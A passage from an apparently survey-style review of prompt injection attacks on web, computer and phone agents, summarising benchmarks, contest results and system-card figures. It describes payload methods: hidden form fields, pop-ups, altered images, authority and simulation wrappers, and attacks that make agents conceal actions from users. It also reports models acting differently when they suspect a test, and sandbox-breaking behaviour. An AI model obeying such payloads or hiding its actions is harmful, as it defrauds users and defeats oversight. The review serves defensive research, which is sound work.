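A filter of this kind can block most attacks and still prevent few successes. Suppose that 90% of payloads use override language and succeed 0.5% of the time on a strong model, while the other 10% fit the task and succeed 5% of the time. A perfect filter for override language would stop 90% of the payloads, but its share of the successful ones would be

(0.90 × 0.005) / (0.90 × 0.005 + 0.10 × 0.05) ≈ 47%

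On a weak model that obeys override language, the same filter would be far more valuable.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can solve the problem. For almost any action, an attacker can claim something that would make it appropriate if true, such as a manager's approval. An agent that can't check the claim must either accept it and risk being fooled, or reject it and sometimes ignore a real approval. The argument is weaker when the agent can look up the approval or ask its user, although each question makes the agent less useful.

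Xu and colleagues propose checking the action instead of the wording. Their defence allows a sensitive action only if the user or a system rule called for it, the task can't be completed safely without it, and a permissions table allows it. In their 56 systems, it cut the attack success rate to zero on both agents they tested, and the agents still completed every task. However, the test favoured the defence, because a safe route always existed and the attacker did not adapt to the new rules. The false payment details that worked on GPT-5 would be a harder case. If the user has asked the agent to pay a bill, all three checks could pass while the money goes to the attacker's account, because the user called for a payment, the task requires one, and the agent has permission to make it.

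## Injections in the pages and screens that agents act on

The false payment details that worked on GPT-5 were text in a bill. On a web page, planted content can also be a button, a form field or a picture, and the agent may click on it. An environmental injection is an injection placed in the page or screen that a web, computer or phone agent perceives and acts on. The term is narrower than "environment injection", which Deng and colleagues use to mean indirect prompt injection.

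Almost all of these agents can click, type, scroll and open a web address, so the attacker has less to guess about their tools. The effect of those actions depends on the site and on the accounts the user has logged in to. For example, an attacker can use an agent to delete a software project only if the agent is working in an account with permission to delete it.

### How agents perceive a page

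A browser turns a page's code into the picture that people see. The agent's software can give the model the code, a screenshot or both. Raw code is long, so many agents instead receive the accessibility tree, which is an outline of the page's elements. The model then picks an element by its number. An agent that works from a plain screenshot has to give the coordinates of the spot to click. In a common hybrid, the software draws numbered boxes on the screenshot and adds a list of the elements in them.

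This choice determines which planted content reaches the model.

| Planted content | Agent given code or an outline | Agent given a screenshot | Agent given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a comment | Reaches it | Reaches it once the text is on the screen | Reaches it |
| Invisible field or label | Reaches it if the outline includes the element | Does not reach it | Reaches it in steps that use the code |
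| Words inside an image | Usually does not reach it | Reaches it if legible | Reaches it if legible |
| Slightly altered pixels | Do not reach it | Can affect it | Can affect it |

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) classifies web agents in much the same way and notes that hybrid agents give attackers more ways in.

### What the attacker can change

Someone who runs a site, or who has slipped code into a software library the site uses, can change everything on it. Other people can add only what the site lets them post, such as a comment, review, listing or product photo. An advertiser can fill an ad slot but can't change the rest of the page.

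Studies that give the attacker control of the whole site can exaggerate how much an injection helps the attacker. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) point out in *WASP* that someone who controls a shop's checkout form can steal the card numbers visitors type into it without hijacking an agent. An attacker who can only post a comment can't steal them that way.

### Text in comments and posts

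Evtimov and colleagues built their benchmark around the weaker attacker. They hosted copies of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and of a forum like Reddit. The attacker could create posts and comments but could not change the layout, add pop-ups or edit what others had written. The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, from downvoting a post to deleting a project, and the researchers checked that each was achievable on the site. They combined each goal with two simple user tasks and two handwritten wrappers, making 84 cases. The payloads were fixed, and in the main test they named the user's task. Each run began by sending the agent to the page with the payload.

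The researchers used a language model to judge whether the agent had left the user's task for the attacker's, and a program to check whether the attacker's goal had been achieved by the end. Across all the agents and defences they tested, the agents started on the attacker's goal in 17 to 86% of cases and completed it in 0 to 17%. The table shows results for agents without an added warning in the system prompt.

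| Agent's model | What the model received | Started | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Outline | 34.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | Outline and marked screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| o1 | Outline | 85.7% | 16.7% |

Evtimov and colleagues call this gap "security through incompetence". Most of the attacker's goals take several steps, and the agents often made mistakes along the way. The researchers labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that it took a first step towards the attacker's goal in nearly half of the cases they examined. It then often clicked on unrelated parts of the page, and sometimes returned to the user's task. The agents also struggled with legitimate tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, using the same software, completed only 2% of a harder set on the two sites.

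If agents' incompetence protects users, better agents will complete more attacks unless they also become harder to hijack. The results fit this prediction, since o1 completed about a fifth of the attacks it started, compared with a twelfth for GPT-4o. These models are old, however, so their low completion rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The researchers also tested a task-agnostic version of the wrappers, which referred only to "your task". Both agents had a warning in their system prompt. With this version, the GPT-4o agent started on the attacker's goal in 7.1% of cases, down from 22.6%, and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent did so in 32.1%, down from 50.0%. Too few attacks were completed to compare the two versions, with one of 84 for each on GPT-4o, and three against none on Claude.

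Not knowing the task therefore reduced this attacker's successful hijacks by between a third and two thirds. WASP's generic wrappers were handwritten templates with the user's request removed, so a more careful attacker might lose fewer hijacks, as Hofer and colleagues found when GPT-5 wrote the payloads.

One of the two wrappers put the attacker's instructions inside the address of a link. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 started on the attacker's goal in 85.7% of cases with the link and 31.0% with plain text, but it completed only two of 42 attacks with the link, against three with plain text. Evtimov and colleagues suspect that the screenshots did not show the whole address, so the agent followed the link without seeing what to do next.

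Shapira and colleagues report much higher success rates, from 80 to 100%, for nine kinds of harm on four web agents, including OpenAI's Operator. Their attacker can post comments or reviews and buy advertisements, but cannot see what the agent sends to its model. The payloads were written by hand. One was a note recommending another site for a more complete analysis, which would suit almost any agent with a research task. The researchers found such notes especially effective with open-ended requests, because the agent plans its own steps and can easily add one.

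They also matched the harm to the agent. For example, the payload that switched on a user's camera targeted agents that run as an extension in the user's own browser, and it worked only if the user had already given some site permission to use the camera. The 80 to 100% success rate was therefore also measured on goals chosen to fit the agent.

### Added form fields

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who controls a page's code but doesn't know the user's request or what the agent has done so far. In the Environmental Injection Attack, the attacker adds a form, or a copy of a field already on the page, with a short note saying that a certain piece of personal data belongs there. The page sends the attacker whatever the agent types into it and removes the field, and the agent usually carries on with its task.

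They tested the attack on 177 steps from tasks on real websites, using saved copies of the pages. The note was a fixed template filled in with the kind of data the nearby genuine field was meant to collect. Of the many settings tested, the attack worked best in one where an agent running on GPT-4V entered the data in the false field 70% of the time. Warnings in the system prompt made almost no difference, perhaps because the note reads like ordinary help text.

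The attack still depends on the user's request, even though the attacker didn't know it. Liao and colleagues selected steps in which the user's task involved entering personal data. An agent comparing prices would not fill in a phone number field.

SeeAct, the agent in these tests, works in two stages. It first decides what to do from the screenshot alone, then also uses the page's code to find the right element. An invisible field can influence only the second stage, so it could divert a name the agent had already decided to type, but it never made the agent type out the user's whole request. When the researchers made the field faintly visible, GPT-4V leaked the full request in up to 16% of cases, while the two open models they tested still never did.

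Liao and colleagues partly answer the objection that a compromised site could steal the data anyway. The user's full request may contain travel plans or other context that nobody types into the page, so ordinary theft from a form can't capture it. This supports the importance of the 16% result but not of the 70% result, which concerns data that the agent was about to enter on the compromised site anyway.

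### Pop-ups and advertisements

A pop-up can interrupt almost any task, so it seems to suit an attacker who knows nothing about the user. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, tested pop-ups on 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks. Averaged across five models from 2024, agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where it appeared.

The attacker in that test knew the user's request, the pop-up's position and the software the agent used. The pop-up followed a fixed design with a short summary of the request as its headline. Clicking it had no effect and the agent continued, so the 86% doesn't measure how often a click would have led to harm. The figure is a share of steps, and an agent could click the same pop-up many times in one run.

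The researchers then replaced the summary with headlines that can be written without knowing the request. They used GPT-4 Turbo for the desktop tests and GPT-4o for the web tests.

| Headline | Desktop, screenshot only | Desktop, marked screenshot and outline | Web, marked screenshot and outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the user's request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Generic virus warning | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
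| Guess based on the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |

The virus warning worked almost as well as the summary on the agent that received only screenshots, but almost never on the web agent. Zhang, Yu and Yang think this is because agents with an outline also received the warning as text, and their safety training on text taught them to avoid it. The web tests also used a different model and different tasks, so the form of the input may explain only part of the difference. On the desktop, attacks that guessed the user's request did worse than attacks that didn't, much as guessing the user's name did in AgentDojo.

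A pop-up can do damage just by keeping an agent from finishing its task. With the virus warning on screen, the desktop agent that received an outline completed 26% of its tasks, compared with 52% without a pop-up. An attacker who only wants to stop agents from working may therefore need to know very little about them.

*SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared pop-ups with other forms of attack on the same six simulated sites. The attacker controls the page's structure, styling and text, but has no access to the agent's system prompt. The payloads came from standard templates and did not adapt to the agent's behaviour. The researchers tested nine models on 30 tasks for each form of attack, and counted an attack as successful if it achieved the attacker's ultimate goal.

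| Form | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | UI-TARS-1.5 | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 96.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 77–100% |
| Advertisement | 66.7% | 46.7% | 3.3% | 3–93% |
| Distracting elements | 30.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 23–50% |
| Injected text | 36.7% | 23.3% | 20.2% | 0–47% |

Every model, including GPT-5, was more vulnerable to pop-ups than to injected text, so a model's resistance to injected text is a poor predictor of its resistance to pop-ups. But the two attacks may also differ in how hard their goals are, since a pop-up that only needs a click achieves its goal sooner than text meant to obtain private data.

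Outsiders can place advertisements more easily than pop-ups, since anyone can try to buy a slot. *AdInject* (2025) studies an attacker who can only use advertisements. It counts an attack as successful when the agent clicks the advertisement, on the grounds that the attacker controls the linked page and can attack more easily from there. That page must still hijack the agent, and the click rate doesn't measure whether it does.

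Rules that require advertisements to be labelled may also make these attacks less effective. When Zhang, Yu and Yang labelled their pop-up as an advertisement, the click rate of the agent that used only screenshots fell from 93.3% to 66.5%. The label had less effect on agents that also received an outline.

### Altered images

An image can contain instructions as visible text. Attackers can also change its pixels slightly, so that it looks like an ordinary photo to people but makes the model more likely to output an action the attacker chose. Tuning these changes usually requires access to the internals of that model or a similar one.

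Some altered images depend heavily on the user's task. *WebInject* (2025) tunes changes to a page's pixels for a particular request. The changes still worked when users reworded the request without changing its meaning much. An attacker using this method must control the page and guess what the user will ask for.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, assumed a much more limited attacker: an ordinary user who uploads one image to a shopping, social media or music site. The attacker doesn't know what the agent was asked to do, what it has already done, where the image will appear or what will surround it. The attacker tries to make the agent open a certain web address, which nearly any web agent can do.

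Two earlier methods had average success rates of only 4 to 11% under these conditions, depending on the model. The researchers' own method, Chameleon, averaged 17 to 50%. An attack succeeded if the model's next action was exactly the one the attacker wanted. Chameleon tunes the image on many simulated versions of the site with different requests and neighbouring content, and the image does not change after the attacker uploads it. The test covered six sites and four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with 1,200 pairs of screenshots and requests per site.

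This attacker didn't need to know the user's request but did need to know the model. An image tuned on one model still had some effect on closely related models. In one test, it succeeded 19% of the time on the model its original target was developed from. No image succeeded in either direction between the three related models and the fourth, which came from a different family. Payloads tuned on text models also lost more of their effect when the model changed than when the task did.

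### Unknown position and surroundings

Sites often rearrange their pages. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran the same search twice on the Chinese shopping site JD.com, and the second results page had different products and banners in different places. Someone who posts a listing can't choose where it ranks or what appears next to it. If it appears far down a long page, an agent that doesn't scroll won't see it.

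An attacker who controls the site can choose the position, and several studies show how much this helps. In tests by Liao and colleagues, false fields just above the genuine one succeeded 39% of the time on average across three models and three designs, compared with 6% at the bottom of the page. The copied field that reached 70% in its best position on GPT-4V averaged 38% over all eight positions. A plainer added form peaked at 67% but averaged 45%, so it would be the better choice for an attacker who can't control the position.

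*AdvAgent* (2024) took injected text that had already worked in a page's code and moved it elsewhere on the page. The effect varied by type of site. The attack's success rate fell to 26% on finance sites but remained as high as 88% on other types.

Whether an attacker needs to know a pop-up's position depends on how the agent perceives the screen. Zhang, Yu and Yang's standard pop-up gave the agent the coordinates or element number to click. When they replaced this with "click here", which requires no knowledge of the position, the click rate of the agent using only screenshots fell from 93.3% to 11.3%. The desktop agent with marked elements still clicked 72.8% of the time, since the software had already numbered the pop-up for it. Their conclusion that attackers don't need to know the position therefore holds only for agents that receive such marks.

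Surrounding content affects an attack's success because it competes for the model's attention. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tuned the Chameleon attack's images on 100 collected screenshots instead of a large range of simulated pages, the average success rate fell from 32.6% to 16.7% on one model and from 50.1% to 34.0% on another. Image size also matters. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) reports the lowest success rates on home-services sites, where dense listings often have small thumbnails.

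### From a first step to a completed attack

A first wrong click leads to a completed attack more often if the rest of the attack resembles the user's task. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents*, an altered picture made an agent choose the attacker's listing on one of 13 websites. The agent usually went on to complete the purchase or booking, and when it didn't, the cause was mostly an outside obstacle. The user already wanted to buy or book something, so the agent only had to continue. Deleting a project in WASP, by contrast, took steps unrelated to the user's request. However, the altered listing only works on agents that are shopping for that kind of thing.

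An attacker can also make completion more likely by studying the agent beforehand. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Rose and colleagues (2026) built a system that watches an agent carry out the user's task, finds places it visits where an outsider could post something, and writes a payload for the best one. The system also has the agent carry out the attacker's goal as an ordinary task, so the payload can include steps that work. If the attack fails, the system revises the wording or tries another place.

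MUZZLE tested 11 pairings of a user task and an attacker's goal on GPT-4o, with five runs each. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs and completed it in 18. That is about 42% of the attacks it started, compared with 8% for GPT-4o in WASP. The comparison is loose because the sites, goals and agent software differ, and MUZZLE could try several payloads within a run. Still, it suggests that detailed guidance from the attacker can partly make up for an agent's incompetence.

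Complicated attack goals remained difficult to achieve. In most runs, the agent began setting up a feed that would keep sending a project's activity to the attacker, but it never finished the long form required. GPT-4o also often abandoned an attack when it came across words such as "delete".

Syros and colleagues report 44 different completed attacks across all their models and agents, but this total is weak evidence of how likely a single planted comment is to succeed. An attacker needs only an ordinary user account to post the final payload, but writing it required knowledge of the user's task and a record of everything the agent exchanged with its model. Some attacks crossed from one site to another. In one, an agent browsing classified advertisements damaged a database on a different site, which requires an agent with access to both.

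Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, measured what adaptation adds when other conditions are the same. They tested an attacker, also called ANGLER, on REEF, their benchmark of nine simulated websites and 8,316 cases. ANGLER builds each attack for an assigned user task, with a goal the site supports. After each run, it receives feedback on how far the attack got, and it bases new attempts on near misses. It has no access to the model's parameters or private reasoning.

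Averaged over eight agents, ANGLER succeeded in 20.36% of runs, against 15.24% for an attacker that didn't adapt, so adaptation raised the success rate by about a third. ANGLER's attacks also cut the share of user tasks the agents completed from 61.9% to 44.4%.

These averages combine environmental injections with other attacks. REEF includes pop-ups, advertisements, distracting elements and injected text, but also attacks that add instructions to the user's own request. Someone who plants content on a public page can't change the user's request and rarely finds out how far a failed attack got, so the rate without adaptation is a closer guide to their chances. That rate also assumes a goal that the site supports.

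Huang and colleagues record separately whether the agent clicked the lure and whether the harmful change was still in place at the end of the run. The attack doesn't count as a success if the agent made the change and then undid it. A test that stops at the click would miss agents that got lost afterwards or repaired the damage.

### Phones

Outsiders have fewer ways to reach a phone agent than a web agent. Android isolates apps from one another (sandboxing), so someone who sends a message can't add hidden fields to the app that displays it or change the app's interface. Many phone agents also perceive only the rendered screen, so hidden code would not reach them. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mobile Probe* that the invisible elements used against web agents are largely unavailable to outsiders on phones.

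They identify two practical channels. An attacker can write ordinary text that a legitimate app will display, such as an email or a social media post. Or the attacker can distribute an altered app that shows a false dialog inside its own window, which needs no special permission. The text works only if the user's task leads the agent to open it. The dialog can interrupt any task that uses the app, but the user must first have installed the altered app.

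The researchers ruled out three other channels. Drawing a window over another app requires a permission that Android doesn't grant by default. Notifications disappear quickly and have little room for text. A false app name or icon can only influence which app the agent opens.

Jin and colleagues' benchmark has 83 cases in 12 apps; 44 use text and 39 use false dialogs. The test system, MobileProbe, has access to the user's task and adapts to the agent. It observes the agent's whole route through the apps, chooses the point where a payload is most likely to work, and revises the payload until it succeeds or the budget runs out. It uses its full control of the simulated phone to plant the content and check the result. They report that MobileProbe succeeded more often than handwritten payloads and earlier automated methods on three types of agent.

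They chose this design because agents take different routes through the same task. If a test plants a payload in one fixed place, an agent that never goes there counts as safe even though the test hasn't measured its resistance. Moving the payload onto each agent's route solves that problem for developers who want to compare agents.

An attacker who has posted a message can't move it in this way, and agents that never open it are simply missed opportunities. The share of agents that the attacker can expect to hijack is

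P(reaches the payload) × P(starts, once reached) × P(completes, once started)

Suppose half of the agents that read a message start on the attacker's goal, and 40% of those complete it. In a test where every agent reads the message, the attack would succeed 20% of the time. If only one in ten agents that use the app opens the message, the attacker should expect to hijack 2% of the agents that use the app.

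## How often injections succeed in contests and developers' tests

Most of the figures for recent frontier models come from public contests, where people write payloads to win prizes, and from developers' tests of their own models. Both put the payload where the agent will almost certainly read it, and both give the attacker far more information and practice than someone posting on a public page would have.

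### The Gray Swan contest

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several developers, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once.

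Each scenario was an unfinished conversation between a user and an agent, with a gap in some outside content for the participant to fill. Eighteen scenarios involved ordinary tools, 15 involved coding, and eight involved operating a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox. The goal is to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

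Participants could read the whole conversation before writing anything. They knew the exact action they had to make the agent take and which tools it had used so far, but not the full tool definitions. The agent then ran for one turn, in which it could make several tool calls. The organisers had chosen harmful actions related to the agent's current work, so the goals were fitted to the task as well as the tools.

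*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts and caused over 60,000 policy violations, a rate of about 3.3%. The overall rate in the newer contest was almost the same, at 3.2%, but this doesn't show that models' resistance was unchanged, because the models and scenarios were different and the earlier contest did not require the attack to stay hidden from the user.

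Success rates in the newer contest ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios that count towards the models' results (the other four belonged to a pilot round), and on Opus in 13. The rate was 4.8% in scenarios with ordinary tools, 3.1% in computer use and 2.5% in coding. Attacks on Gemini succeeded unusually often in computer use, at 16.2% of attempts.

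These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try a payload and look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The overall success rate was 3.2% of 271,588 tries, or 12.8% of 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues count tries, including those that participants never submitted.

### Attacks that have to stay hidden

To succeed in most scenarios, a payload had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One was always whether the reply concealed the attack, and some scenarios also required a false explanation. Every score had to be above 7. (Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model.)

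Dziemian and colleagues chose this rule because users usually read only an agent's final answer. If that answer looks normal and doesn't mention that the agent moved a calendar event, the user has no reason to check for the change and undo it.

The rule makes the contest's rates lower than those of benchmarks such as AgentDojo, which count the harmful action whether or not the agent mentions it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent took the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those, so the published rate is 8.5%. For the Claude models, dividing the published rate by the share that passed the second check gives a rough estimate of how often the agent took the action.

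| Model | Took the action and hid it | Share of harmful actions that stayed hidden | Took the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% | about 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | about 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | about 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | about 2.1% |

By this estimate, Opus took harmful actions about two thirds as often as Haiku. Its published rate is less than half of Haiku's mainly because it was more likely to reveal what had happened. Such disclosure helps the user, but not if the action is an irreversible payment or nobody reads the reply.

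### Which wording worked

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, averaging four per attempt. Their results can be used to compare wording that needs no knowledge of the task with wording that fits it.

| Strategy | Success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| False reasoning written as if it were the agent's own | 4.3% | 13,878 |
| Impersonating an authority or the user | 3.4% | 111,270 |
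| Hiding the instruction in ordinary content | 3.4% | 103,305 |
| Urgency or emergency | 3.3% | 64,244 |
| Condition or trigger | 3.2% | 10,072 |
| Claiming the action is a step the user's task requires | 3.1% | 41,416 |
| Emotional appeal | 1.6% | 1,152 |

Coercive framing (authority and urgency) succeeded about as often as exploitative framing (ordinary content and required steps). This doesn't necessarily contradict Hofer and colleagues' observation that GPT-5 mostly ignored claims of authority, because the contest's figures pool all 13 models and most successes were against the weaker ones. Most attempts also mixed several strategies, and a participant who impersonated an administrator had read the scenario first and could tailor the order to it.

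False reasoning succeeded most often, perhaps because ten of the 13 models ran with extended reasoning turned off. Conditional payloads did no better than average, whereas Szczepaniak and colleagues found them far more successful than direct orders. This advantage had little chance to appear in the contest because the agent ran for a single turn, so a payload that waits for the user's next message would never take effect.

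### Attacks reused on other models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, on all 13 models and two others. Each attack stayed in the scenario it was written for, so the test shows what happens when an attacker knows the task but not the model.

The results depended on which model an attack had first beaten. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus, and 1% succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws attention to the same asymmetry. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which contributed to the study.)

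An attacker who doesn't know which model will read a payload should therefore practise on the most resistant one available. This takes many attempts, because only about one in 200 worked on Opus. The earlier tests found that changing the model reduced an attacker's success more than changing the task did, but their payloads came from weaker models such as o3-mini and Qwen3-4B, which may be part of the reason they did so badly on other models.

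Over the whole set, 53% of the attacks succeeded on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus. These success rates are higher than the contest's because the set contains only attacks that had already worked at least once, including 44 that had worked on Opus. On the Claude and GPT models, about half or more of the attacks that had worked on a model before succeeded on it again, so at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes on Opus probably came from those 44.

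Many payloads that had worked once failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model in the same scenario. Each contest attempt had only one run.

### Attacks reused across scenarios

The contest attacks closest to a generic payload are those that Dziemian and colleagues call universal attacks. They compared the wording of successful attacks by computer, linked nearly identical ones into groups, and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest group has 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Its wrapper describes the agent's surroundings as a simulation and is written as if it were the control panel. The group with the next widest reach worked in eight scenarios and used a formal document that claimed to replace the agent's guidelines.

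Both wrappers are coercive and need no knowledge of the user's task, so the result shows that one such wrapper can work with many different goals. It doesn't show how often the wrapper works, because the researchers searched only among successes. The same wrapper may have failed many times in the other 20 scenarios, or even in the 21 where it eventually worked. CAISI writes that such families "were often able to transfer across scenarios and models", but the reruns after the contest changed only the model, not the scenario.

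The five groups are also small, with 117 attacks in total, at most a few per cent of the successful attacks. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, and could change the goal and a few words to suit each scenario. Running those attacks in scenarios they were not written for, changing only the goal, would show how well the wrapper works for an attacker who doesn't know the task. Leaving the goal unchanged as well would come closer to testing an attacker who doesn't know the tools either.

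### A later round

Dziemian and colleagues promised regular new rounds, and results from one appear in the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on the model's safety and abilities. Participants attacked frontier models in 28 new scenarios, and 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models make up the benchmark. Anthropic ran these fixed attacks on its own models without added safeguards, and on other developers' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. The table gives the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

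| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the success rate was 0.2% on Opus 5, 0.5% on Opus 4.8 and 3.1% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but does not consider its result comparable, because participants had attacked that model directly when they wrote the payloads.

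Anthropic produced this table comparing its own products with its competitors', which is a reason for caution. It also proposed the first contest and, like the other participating developers, received the full record of attacks on its own models. If it trained later models on that record, they may resist this style of attack better than an unfamiliar one. The table's large gap between Claude and GPT models only partly agrees with the first contest, where both families did well.

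Anthropic stopped reporting results on the benchmark from the 2025 contest because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A fixed set of attacks quickly becomes less useful as a test, even when hundreds of people wrote it.

### Attackers that adapt

A fixed payload resembles what a blind attacker plants, but developers also want to know what a persistent attacker could achieve. The Opus 5 system card reports three such tests. In the coding and computer use tests, Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan that improves its payloads through practice, had 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser use test, professional testers had ten attempts per scenario.

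The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were probes, which inspect a tool's result before the model acts on it. The browser test used a stronger setting that adds a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. All results below are for models with extended thinking.

| Setting | Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, safeguards | Scenarios, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
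| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Browser use | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser use | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

The results for the three settings are not comparable. Shade practised on the computer-use cases themselves. For coding, it practised on the same scenarios but with earlier models, so the 0.56% measures how well attacks developed against those models work on Opus 5. The browser test included only environments in which the agent was sure to see the payload.

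A model's rank also changes with the setting. Mythos 5 was about as resistant as Opus 5 in coding, with an injection success rate of 0.45%, but in the browser injections succeeded against it in 29.7% of attempts. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser, at 0.93%, and worse in computer use, at 2.25%. An attacker who knows neither the model nor the kind of agent can't estimate the odds of success from one headline figure.

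No attack got past the full safeguards on Opus 5 in the browser in any of the 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%.

The table also shows why planting many variants gains less than simple multiplication suggests. In computer use, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. None of the 200 attempts in each of the other 13 scenarios succeeded.

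Older figures show the same clustering. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, in which one attempt on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 100 attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

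The actual 63% suggests that some cases block nearly every injection while others are easy to attack. A blind attacker can't tell which kind a given agent will be.

### Figures that don't fit in the same table

Other developers use different tests, so comparing their results directly with Anthropic's would be misleading. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, indirect injections had average success rates of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks through the chat, written by OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

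The three models rank in the opposite order in OpenAI's test from Anthropic's, where Luna was by far the easiest to hijack and Sol the hardest. The differences in OpenAI's figures are small, and the two companies used different attacks. Still, because the ranking reverses between tests, it is little help in predicting which of the three would resist an unfamiliar payload.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a system that works through the screen, with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. These last two percentages match 11 and eight scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test also has 14. If it is the same test, the number of scenarios in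 which an injection succeeded without safeguards fell from 11 on Opus 4.6 to seven on Opus 4.8 and one on Opus 5.

Safeguards have improved separately from the models. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, Anthropic used an attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. On Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model, the new safeguards cut the rate from 13.8% to 2.0%, which is lower than the 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards.

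Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model states that it did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Test results may also become a poorer guide to real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of one model, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, injections will succeed less often in tests than in real use.

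### Faults in static benchmarks

People run contests and test agents against adaptive attackers partly because fixed benchmarks have serious faults. Debenedetti and colleagues, who built AgentDojo, called its attacks "relatively simple" and suggested limiting the length or format of payloads to represent real attackers better.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a more basic problem in several AgentDojo tasks. The payload replaces information the agent needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill the user wants to pay, so the agent can't finish the job even if it ignores the payload. A real attacker who adds a comment to a page usually leaves the rest of the page intact.

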